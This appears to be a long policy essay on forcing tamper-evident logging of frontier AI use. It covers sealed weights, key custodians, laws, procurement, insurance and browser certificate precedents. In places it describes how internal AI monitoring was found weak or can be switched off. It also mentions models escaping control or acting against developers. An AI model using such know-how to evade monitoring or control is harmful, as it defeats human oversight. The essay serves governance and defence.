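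In the other incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate Claude's answers while its filters against biological weapons were off. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this lasted eleven months, and the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. A required log should not depend on a setting that staff can change for some other reason.

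Anthropic has since tightened its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems containing weights, and that its clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic has also extended monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents. It is building controls to keep employees from "accidentally" running agents with weaker protections, but that stated purpose does not cover an executive who does so deliberately to plot a coup.

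### METR's reviews

METR, an independent group that tests frontier models, has examined several developers' internal monitoring. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the same months, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August. In October, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also found several weaknesses.

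In October, METR also published a review of the part of Anthropic's August report that covers misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that Anthropic has since described for independent evaluators.

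Anthropic could also veto or redact what Jurkovic and colleagues wrote. It redacted nothing, and they say their conclusions did not change during its review. The part they reviewed is mainly about what a model might do on its own rather than what a human plotter might do, and a human plotter may have the authority to turn the monitoring off. According to the blog's summary, Anthropic acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the system.

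### Banks, missiles and domain names

Other institutions have long required two people for dangerous or high-value actions. In many banks, two employees each know half of a vault's combination, and one employee enters a large payment and another approves it. These rules stop an employee from stealing alone, but the bank's managers can change them.

American nuclear forces have a similar rule, which requires two officers in a launch centre to act together to fire a missile. It does not bind the president, who can order a launch without anyone else's consent. The rule prevents subordinates from acting without authority, and two-person approval inside an AI company cannot be relied on to do more than that.

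People who operate a lock may also weaken it if they fear it will get in their way. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied this.

ICANN, which coordinates domain names, comes closer to split custody. It keeps the top signing key for DNSSEC, the system for signing domain-name records, at two sites. Each site has seven trusted outsiders, and at least three of them normally have to take part before ICANN's staff can use the key. When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, several of these outsiders posted their physical keys to ICANN and watched by video as the staff used the signing key. They did this openly and for a good reason, but it gave the staff possession of the physical keys. Custodians of AI weights would need to agree in advance what to do in an emergency,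 because a plotter could fake one to gain access.

### What a developer could seal today

Much of the technology is already on sale. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, whereas newer ones can protect an entire virtual machine running ordinary programs. Google, Microsoft and Amazon offer some form of this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes software that hashes a model's weights once at startup, then signs statements linking that model to particular inputs and outputs. An auditor could use these statements to check whether a log entry came from the customers' model or the unrestricted copy.

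Developers also have a commercial reason to build most of this. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private services by mid-2027, partly because the same protection that hides customers' prompts can also prevent theft of the weights. A developer with such a service would mainly need to add the log and hand over control of the approved list.

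The case against feasibility is strongest for AI chips, which do most of the computing. The Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper leaves out the high-speed links between these chips, although a frontier model may run on many chips at once. *CloakLM* (2026) finds that engineers have largely neglected the security of weights in the chips' memory. Google's AI chips, which Anthropic also uses, did not support confidential computing in October 2025, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper for offering an overview without deployable software.

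Sealing a finished model that runs on suitable Nvidia chips therefore looks achievable now, at least against staff who can't break the hardware. Sealing training and research as well would take much longer, and until then the executive could probably find a readable copy.

### An order from the chief executive

Suppose a developer has sealed one model completely, and the chief executive orders the engineers to remove the lock. Even willing engineers can't do it, because the key service won't accept a new program without three custodians' signatures. Dismissing the custodians doesn't help, because their signatures are still required.

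The chief executive has more power over the next model. The company owns the training code, the data and often the chips, so it could leave the next model unsealed. The executive might have to wait only a few months for it. The custodians would notice if a newly released model had never come to them, but they might not hear of one that the company kept for itself. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, points to Anthropic's Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 voluntarily, but a plotter would not disclose such a model.

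Outside evaluators with access to the company could look for such models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies.

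Revoking the evaluators' access would at least warn outsiders. If the evaluators left suddenly, or the custodians heard nothing about a model that employees were already using, outsiders would have a reason to ask questions before a plot succeeded. Employees would also know that running an unsealed frontier model broke a published commitment, whatever reason the chief executive gave. But a developer that adopted the lock voluntarily could announce that it was dropping the lock for commercial reasons, and nobody outside could stop it unless a law or binding contract required the lock.

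## Could the law refuse unlogged use?

A developer that seals its weights voluntarily can later change its mind. A law could take away that choice in three ways. It could punish companies afterwards for failing to keep records. It could require permission to run a frontier model and grant it only to companies that log. Or it could deny legal effect to unrecorded acts, so that an unlogged order would bind no one. AI laws so far rely mostly on punishment. Denying legal effect is most like a browser rejecting a certificate, but it works only on acts that need legal backing.

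### What the EU makes companies record

*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can trace what the systems did and spot risks. High-risk systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

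Providers must keep the logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work. Other laws, such as those on data protection, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control, so if a cloud host held them, the provider and the deployer might each argue that they had no logs to keep.

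None of the three articles requires anyone to publish a log or make it tamper-evident. A company that edited its logs might break the law without an inspector finding out. The logs may also leave out what an investigator most needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical records of inputs, outputs and errors don't adequately show who delegated what to the system, or whether anyone really supervised it.

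These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

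Capability alone does not make a general-purpose model such as Claude high-risk, so the executive's request for a plan to seize power would probably fall outside the logging duties even if the company were in Paris. The European Commission also says the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. One of the Act's recitals exempts a company's purely internal use of its own general-purpose model from the duties on such models, as long as the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

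The 2026 amendments let the EU's AI Office order companies under its supervision to retain any data it considers necessary for checking compliance, and fine those that disobey. The office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include a chatbot. But an order can't recover prompts that nobody stored before it arrived.

### Reports on internal use

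Laws that deal with internal use require reports instead of logs. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, examines California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All three require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the risks that remain. The EU code is voluntary, since a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest including signs of insider threats in the reports, mainly in confidential submissions to regulators.

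The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to a California Legislature analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The reduced maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these developers.

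The executive's request might not belong in such a summary. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. A model that writes a coup plan for an executive who is supervising it does none of these. The risk might qualify if the model then attacked the government's communications on its own.

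The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and also requires confidential summaries, but they are due every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

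Neither state's law nor the EU code requires a developer to record every internal prompt or keep a tamper-evident public log. SB 53 does require developers to retain some information for five years, but only what they redact from the documents they publish. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own precautions while public bodies verify the claims. For internal use, those bodies would be checking a company's summary of activity that only the company can see.

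However, both state laws could give some legal force to a voluntary lock on the weights. Each requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework that the weights would load only into software that logs every prompt, breaking that promise would violate the law even if nobody was harmed. The chief executive could still withdraw the promise, but the company would have to publish and justify the change within 30 days. That might warn employees and journalists, though a plotter could have a month to act before the change was published and face a fine of only $1 million in California.

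Someone would also have to discover the violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report such a risk to the state's attorney general. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those reports normally go to the company's officers and directors, but not automatically to any officer or director accused in the report. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, reports in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier developers. An auditor could confirm that a lock existed, but would find it harder to rule out a second copy of the model without one.

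### Bankers on WhatsApp

American financial regulators have long made people keep records that could incriminate them. Securities firms must preserve their business messages. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring firms to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. It now also accepts records with an audit trail that shows every change.

Bankers got around this by discussing business on their own phones, by text and on WhatsApp, so the messages never reached the archive. In December 2021 regulators fined JPMorgan $200 million over such messages. ThinkAdvisor's *16 Firms Must Pay $2B Over Text Message Violations* (2022) put total penalties at $2.01 billion by September 2022, and reported that the firms the SEC fined that month had failed to preserve most of these messages. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties*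 later counted nearly $3.6 billion in penalties from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission since December 2021. Twelve more firms had to pay penalties in January 2025, according to Global Relay's *New year, same SEC as 12 firms hit with $63 million*.

Regulators could impose these penalties without proving that the missing messages discussed a fraud, because failing to keep them was itself an offence. Firms admitted their failures and had to hire independent consultants to review their procedures. A similar law for AI would let a prosecutor act on an unlogged session without knowing what the executive had asked.

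But the fines did not recover the messages. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* quotes an SEC statement that the failures deprived it of evidence in its investigations and involved supervisors and senior managers, who should have enforced the rule. The fines were also small for the largest banks. JPMorgan's $200 million fine equalled about a day and a half of its 2021 profit of about $48 billion.

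Missing prompts would be harder to discover than missing messages. A WhatsApp message also exists on the other person's phone, where an investigator may find it, but when an executive prompts a model alone, no one else has a copy.

### Permission before use

A licensing law could apply earlier by making it an offence to run a frontier model without permission. Regulators might license only developers that had sealed their weights and let independent custodians decide which programs could use them. The regulators could withdraw the licence if the log stopped receiving entries.

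New York already has a weak form of advance control. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but it need not describe how the company uses its models. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to take two Claude models off the market, which showed that governments can also stop a model already in use.

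Licensing works best for activities that are hard to hide. Inspectors could easily find an unlicensed nuclear power station, but they would struggle to find eight chips in a data centre running a second copy of a licensed model. Legislators would therefore need help from companies that control something the model requires. They could order cloud hosts to disconnect machines that supplied no log receipts, custodians to withhold keys, or chipmakers to build in a check. The Chip Security Act would not require such a check.

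A law that bound every cloud host in a country would also help hosts that are willing to refuse unlogged use but fear losing business, because developers could not move their unlogged work to a more lenient host in that country.

### Acts without legal effect until someone records them

Some laws make an unrecorded act useless to the person who wants to rely on it. In the United States, section 1507 of title 44 of the federal code does this to certain documents that agencies must publish in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Such a document is not valid against someone who does not actually know of it until the agency has filed it with the Office of the Federal Register and a copy is available for public inspection. An agency therefore can't enforce an unfiled rule against a company that has never heard of it.

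Congress passed the original law in 1935, after government lawyers found that an oil regulation they had been enforcing had accidentally dropped out of the official text. The law is less strict than Chrome, because someone who already knows of an unfiled rule can't use section 1507 to escape it. The publication duty also exempts presidential orders that bind only federal agencies and their staff, so an order to soldiers or intelligence officers could take effect in secret.

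British company law treats lenders similarly. A company that borrows money may give the lender a charge, which is a claim on its property if it fails to repay. The company or lender normally has 21 days to send the details to Companies House, the public register. If neither does, the Companies Act 2006 makes the charge void against other creditors, an administrator, and a liquidator, who sells the company's assets if it fails.

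Suppose a failed company owes £1 million to suppliers and £1 million to a bank that has a charge over the company's factory. The factory is the company's only asset and sells for £1 million. Ignoring costs, the bank gets the whole £1 million if the charge was registered. If it wasn't, the bank and the suppliers get £500,000 each.

The bank therefore has a strong reason to check that the charge is registered, even if no inspector visits. The registrar's certificate works like a log receipt, because it proves that the details arrived in time. The penalty is also limited. The company still owes the debt, which becomes payable at once, and a court can allow late registration, for instance after an honest mistake.

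These laws share an important feature with Certificate Transparency, because the party that needs the act to count loses something if nobody records it.

### Which AI-assisted acts need the law?

The executive with a coup plan would lose nothing under such a law, because the plan and the code that comes with it can be useful without being legally valid.

A plot may later need documents that other people obey because they believe they are lawful. The table shows how a new law might treat some of these acts if officials used AI to prepare them.

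| AI-assisted act | Who could refuse it | What could happen without a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| A new regulation | A court | The government could not enforce it |
| A tax demand or refusal of benefits | A tribunal | An official would have to decide again |
| A surveillance warrant | A judge, then the phone company | The surveillance would not begin |
| A large public payment | The treasury's payment office | The money would stay in the account |
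| An order to police or troops | The officer who receives it | The officer would have no duty to obey |

An officer can't tell whether a model helped write an order, so the law could require proof every time, as Chrome does. Every surveillance warrant or order to deploy troops would need either a log receipt or a named official's signed declaration that nobody had used AI to prepare it. The plotter could find someone to sign a false declaration, but that person would risk prosecution and might refuse. Anyone who received an order with neither document would have a simple reason to wait.

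As with an agent's signed requests, the receipt would have to cover both the order and the prompts that led to it. A valid receipt would show only that they had been logged, so the officer would still have to judge whether the order was lawful.

Cancelling every unlogged decision would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. For example, if an official granted someone a pension with the help of an unlogged model, the government could later use its own mistake to take the pension away. The law should instead stop the government from enforcing an unlogged decision against a citizen, but let the citizen rely on it. Section 1507 is similarly one-sided, since it protects members of the public from unfiled documents.

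During an attack, people could die if a broken log left soldiers waiting for a receipt. The law could let an urgent order take effect immediately and lapse after, say, six hours unless a receipt arrived. That would suit a missile defence unit better than troops sent to occupy a parliament, who might finish before the order lapsed. Orders to act against domestic institutions should therefore need a receipt beforehand.

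### When the government is the suspect

Existing AI laws largely exempt governments where secret use could be most dangerous. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. A private company running a model solely for an intelligence agency is therefore exempt too. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that other laws might limit the exception, and that national security is hard to separate from public security, such as ordinary policing. A court might eventually reject a government's broad use of the exception, but the ruling might come too late to stop a plot.

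California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The RAISE Act has the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, and its definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental organisations and individuals. That exclusion would not cover an unlawful federal plot, but state officials might have no record showing that the plot was unlawful.

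The federal government can also try to remove state rules. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. Congress could override state laws, but an executive order alone cannot repeal them. Even a strict federal logging law would depend on prosecutors to enforce it, and they might report to the suspect. A licensing agency could also exempt the government's own project.

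Independent courts would make it harder for a government to rely on unlogged acts, but they can act only on cases that reach them. From October 2001, the US National Security Agency intercepted some Americans' international calls and collected phone records without the court orders that a 1978 law appeared to require. The administration argued that the president's wartime powers made the orders unnecessary. Phone companies helped. Qwest reportedly refused to hand over records without a court's approval, but it could protect only its own customers. In 2008 Congress granted immunity from lawsuits to the companies that had cooperated, which gave companies less reason to refuse next time.

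South Korea is a closer test of what happens when someone tries to take power without the required record. Its constitution requires the president's official acts to be in writing and countersigned by the prime minister and the ministers concerned. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 without those signatures, and soldiers still entered the National Assembly. Lawmakers stopped him by voting against the declaration within three hours. Four months later, the Constitutional Court included the missing signatures among its reasons for removing him from office.

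Prosecutors accused Yoon and others of preparing a signed version after the event and then destroying it. A tamper-evident log could have exposed the backdating, but it could have stopped the soldiers that night only if their commanders had checked for a receipt before sending them.

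## Could government buyers and insurers refuse?

A government can refuse unlogged use without passing a law, by requiring logging in its contracts to buy AI. An insurer can decline to cover a company that keeps no log. Neither can block the executive's request for a plan to seize power when it is made, but both could make unlogged use expensive for the executive's company.

### No log, no payment

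A public buyer could reject bidders who can't supply log receipts, make the winner certify that it logs every request, and pay only for requests that appear in the log, so that the supplier loses money on each one it leaves out. If a supplier billed a ministry for a million requests at two cents each but had logged only 970,000, the ministry would pay $19,400 instead of $20,000. But this works only for use that somebody bills for. It would give the supplier no reason to log the executive's use of a model to plan a coup, because the ministry would never be billed for it.

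To cover use by a developer's own staff, the government would have to refuse all business with any developer that left any use of its models unlogged. It already does something similar with Chinese telecoms equipment. Since August 2020, American law has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese firms, even in work unrelated to the contract.

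A false certification can cost a supplier more than the contract is worth. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to get paid may owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows of the lie can sue on the government's behalf and usually keeps 15 to 30% of the money recovered. In 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP gave itself a cybersecurity score of 104, close to the maximum of 110. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but MORSECORP didn't correct it until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. The company paid $4.6 million to settle the case, and the whistleblower received $851,000.

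The threat weakens if the agency doesn't enforce its own terms. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a false statement leads to liability only if it matters to the decision to pay, and that an agency's habit of paying despite known violations is strong evidence that the statement didn't matter. An agency that ignored missing receipts for a year might therefore lose the power to punish them. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss a whistleblower's suit, which it might do if the unlogged work was for the administration itself.

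### What American agencies must record

Federal agencies have to log a great deal, but mostly to catch hackers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for agencies on the president's behalf, issued a logging memorandum, M-21-31, in 2021. In May 2026 its director replaced it with *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), explaining that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Agencies must now keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The old total was 30 months, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*.

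The logs must help investigators find out who performed an operation, what data they opened or changed, and whether anyone's privileges increased. The rules also cover systems that suppliers run for an agency. Agencies must eventually start hashing their logs regularly to check that they are intact, though an agency that keeps both the logs and the hashes could replace them together. Vought doesn't mention prompts or answers, and exempts national security systems and certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

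FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, has a similar gap. Its standard security requirements make providers record events such as logins, administrators' actions and changes to data, but don't specifically require a record of each prompt.

OMB's main memoranda on AI, from 2025, don't require one either. They require agencies to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, monitor those that affect people most, and protect government data in contracts. An inventory might show that an agency uses a chatbot to summarise documents, but not who used it or what they asked. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories.

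### The government's terms for buying AI

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, came closer in its new AI clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first public draft, required suppliers to log and justify every time their staff viewed government data, and to let the government see that log. It also required suppliers to provide tools with which agencies could keep detailed records of all processing, but it did not require agencies to use those tools or show the records to anyone outside.

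The same draft would have licensed the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred it from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies. If a supplier had programmed its model to run only after a log returned a receipt, an agency might have called that requirement a discretionary policy and demanded that the supplier remove it.

GSA softened the terms in June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, the revised draft limited the licence to the purposes in each contract and called for audit logs that track activity without displaying government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final version, which took effect on 19 October. The policy generally doesn't apply to AI that contractors use internally, so it leaves out a developer's own staff. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time, so an agency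 could act on a missing log. Will doesn't mention a duty for agencies to record their own prompts.

A new definition in the clause could even make outside logging harder. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says the clause defines "Government Usage Context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its non-public activities. A log showing only when and how often a ministry's staff used a model could fit that definition. The clause also overrides any conflicting supplier terms, so a supplier would be unwise to send such entries to a public log without the agency's consent.

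European public bodies can ask for more. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for buying AI. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to make the system record events automatically. A city could put this in a contract today, although the matching duties in the AI Act don't start until December 2027. But the clauses are voluntary, and they concern the system the city buys, not what the supplier's executives do with the underlying model.

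### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department used its buying power to demand fewer limits on how it could use AI. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept an "any lawful use" term, and it refused on the 26th. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises these events from a court opinion.

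Anthropic's contract, awarded in 2025, was worth at most $200 million, and the department could have bought from someone else. Instead, Built In reports, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

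Anthropic challenged two designations, made under different laws, and the courts disagreed. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one in March, saying that the government was free not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it publicly, according to DW. Lin made the block permanent on 27 August, on grounds including free speech and due process, MeriTalk reports. The ruling did not oblige the department to keep buying, as Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, finding ample support for the department's view that Claude posed a national-security risk.

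The central dispute was over permitted uses, not logging. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work, while Anthropic wanted two exceptions. A supplier that insisted on an independent log would be adding another condition. It would probably meet similar resistance and might lose the work to a competitor. The forum essay *When the court said Orwellian* reports that xAI had agreed unconditionally and that OpenAI had signed an "any lawful use" term, although OpenAI said its agreement still ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

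Yet either side's terms would be hard to enforce without records. Anthropic could hardly tell whether the department was using Claude to watch Americans unless it saw some record of that use. An "any lawful use" term still requires someone to judge which uses were lawful, and without a log only the department would have the evidence.

The department has a reasonable case against giving such a log to a supplier. The supplier might cut off a model in the middle of an operation, and foreign spies would want to know which units were using it and when. Giving a secret, tamper-evident log to a court or a committee of Congress instead would meet much of this objection. An inspector general inside the department would be a weaker choice, because the president can dismiss inspectors general.

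### How an insurer turns a risk into a rule

Insurers usually first exclude a new risk from their ordinary policies. Some then sell cover for it through an endorsement (an amendment to the policy) or a separate policy. Finally, they ask buyers to adopt a control that reduces losses, and they refuse to cover buyers who won't, or charge them more.

Multi-factor authentication spread in roughly this way. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. After ransomware losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, many insurers stopped offering full cyber cover to companies that didn't use it.

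In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company had stated that it required an extra login check for administrators. Hackers attacked it with ransomware the following month, and Travelers found that the check protected only the firewall, not the server the hackers had broken into. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy, and in August the two companies agreed to treat it as if it had never existed.

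An insurer could treat a false promise to log AI use in the same way, and one unlogged server would put a company in much the same position as one unprotected server. But Travelers relied on a signed form and learned it was false only after the attack. Cancelling cover punishes the company too late to prevent the harm, and it can leave the company's victims with less money to claim.

### AI exclusions and AIUC-1

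Insurers have mostly reached the stage of excluding AI risks from cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. None of these exclusions requires usage logs, because they apply however carefully the company behaves.

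The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure AI agents, goes further by linking its cover to a certification standard called AIUC-1. Companies seeking certification undergo an outside audit and repeated technical tests. The standard calls for them to log what their AI system does, including its outputs where permitted, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. Each certified company keeps its own logs, and the insurer doesn't check a receipt before each answer. The certificate covers an agent that the company offers to customers, so a developer could certify its product without logging its executives' private use.

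Insurers will discount premiums for logging only by as much as logging saves them. Take a company with a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million insured loss, which costs its insurer $500,000 a year on average. If logs helped the company stop incidents sooner and so cut that cost by a fifth, the insurer could take up to $100,000 off the premium. A company that could log its use for $60,000 would accept that discount.

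### What card companies made shops record

Private contracts can make logging compulsory across an industry, as they have for payment cards. Visa, Mastercard and other card networks require anyone who stores, processes or transmits card data to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS. The networks impose this requirement by contract on the banks that handle card payments, which then impose it on shops. A shop that breaks the rules can face charges from its bank and eventually lose the ability to take cards.

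The standard's tenth requirement covers logging, including logging of what insiders do. Companies must record each individual's access to card data, all administrator actions, and any time someone starts, stops or pauses the logging. They must protect the logs from alteration and keep them for a year, with the last three months ready for immediate analysis. An AI company that applied the same rules to its model weights would have a record of the executive's session, or at least of when someone switched off the logging.

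Compliance has been patchy, though. Verizon found that only 27.9% of the organisations it studied maintained full compliance in 2019. Most small shops assess themselves, and even passing an outside assessment doesn't guarantee security. Assessors certified the retailer Target in September 2013, and two months later hackers began stealing details of about 40 million cards from its tills. Card machines don't require proof of logging before each sale, so a shop can take payments for months after its logging has failed.

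### Buyers and insurers against the browser's conditions

The table compares buyers and insurers with browsers on the five conditions that make a browser's refusal of unlogged certificates effective.

| Condition | Government buyer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the item before it takes effect | Only for its own staff's prompts, if its systems demand receipts | No; it checks when it sells or renews a policy |
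| Independent of maker and user | Independent of the supplier, but often the user itself | Yes, though it wants to keep the customer |
| Cheap to check | Yes for receipts; no for a search for hidden copies | Cheap if it trusts a form; expensive if it inspects |
| Refusal destroys the item's value | No; the supplier loses a sale, but the answer still works | No; the company loses cover, but the answer still works |
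| Hard to avoid | Only for suppliers that need government business | No; a rich company can go without insurance |

The card networks meet the last condition better than insurers do, because few shops can survive without Visa and Mastercard. Leading AI developers can manage with little insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle possible claims, because insurers were reluctant to provide enough cover. Legislators could prevent this by making liability insurance compulsory, as they do for cars, but insurers would still choose controls based on the claims they expected to pay.

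A seizure of power would produce few such claims. Standard American liability policies exclude injury that the policyholder intended, and damage caused by insurrection, revolution or "usurped power". Victims would also struggle to win damages in courts that the plotters controlled. Some insurers sell cover against coups, but to businesses that want to protect their factories or offices. These insurers base the price on the country's stability, and they have no contract with the AI company that would let them demand a log.

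## What power would the refusing party gain?

A rule against unlogged use works only if people can't get the same model elsewhere, so a few parties must control access. Those parties could then refuse access for other reasons. A log operator who can block an executive's secret request for a coup plan can also block requests from a newspaper, a rival company or a foreign hospital, and anyone planning to seize power would want that ability. Browser makers have had comparable power over websites for years. In June 2026, the US government cut off access to two frontier models by sending a single letter.

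### How Chrome removed Symantec and Entrust

Google can use Chrome to demand signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) and also to reject everything that a certificate authority issues. It did the latter to Symantec, which it had already forced to log its certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) traces the decision to a public forum post in January 2017 about questionable certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google said it had lost confidence in Symantec's systems as a whole.

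Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists the steps by which Chrome stopped trusting certificates from Symantec's old systems. Chrome 65 rejected those issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, in April 2018, rejected those issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Symantec had to log its certificates. Chrome 70 rejected nearly all the rest from October 2018. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert instead of building new systems that browsers would trust.

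Google's Chrome Security Team (2024) announced a similar decision about Entrust, another large authority, on 27 June 2024. It cited six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Google did not cite missing log entries, but it used log receipts (SCTs) to carry out the decision. Chrome now rejects Entrust certificates whose SCTs are dated after 11 November 2024. Entrust couldn't avoid the cut-off by backdating a certificate, because the logs sign the SCT dates. DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, gives cut-offs of 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla.

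Google built a system to make certificates public and later used it to shut out one company, Entrust, for other reasons. Those reasons were good, the evidence was public, and other browser makers reached the same conclusion. Website owners had more than four months to find another certificate authority. Certificates that Entrust issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, and companies could override the block on their own machines.

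But Google also chose the standard and judged whether Entrust met it. Chrome's published policy requires an authority to offer users "value" that exceeds the risk of keeping it on the list. A less careful company could use a standard this broad to remove almost any authority.

### Europe's attempt to limit browsers

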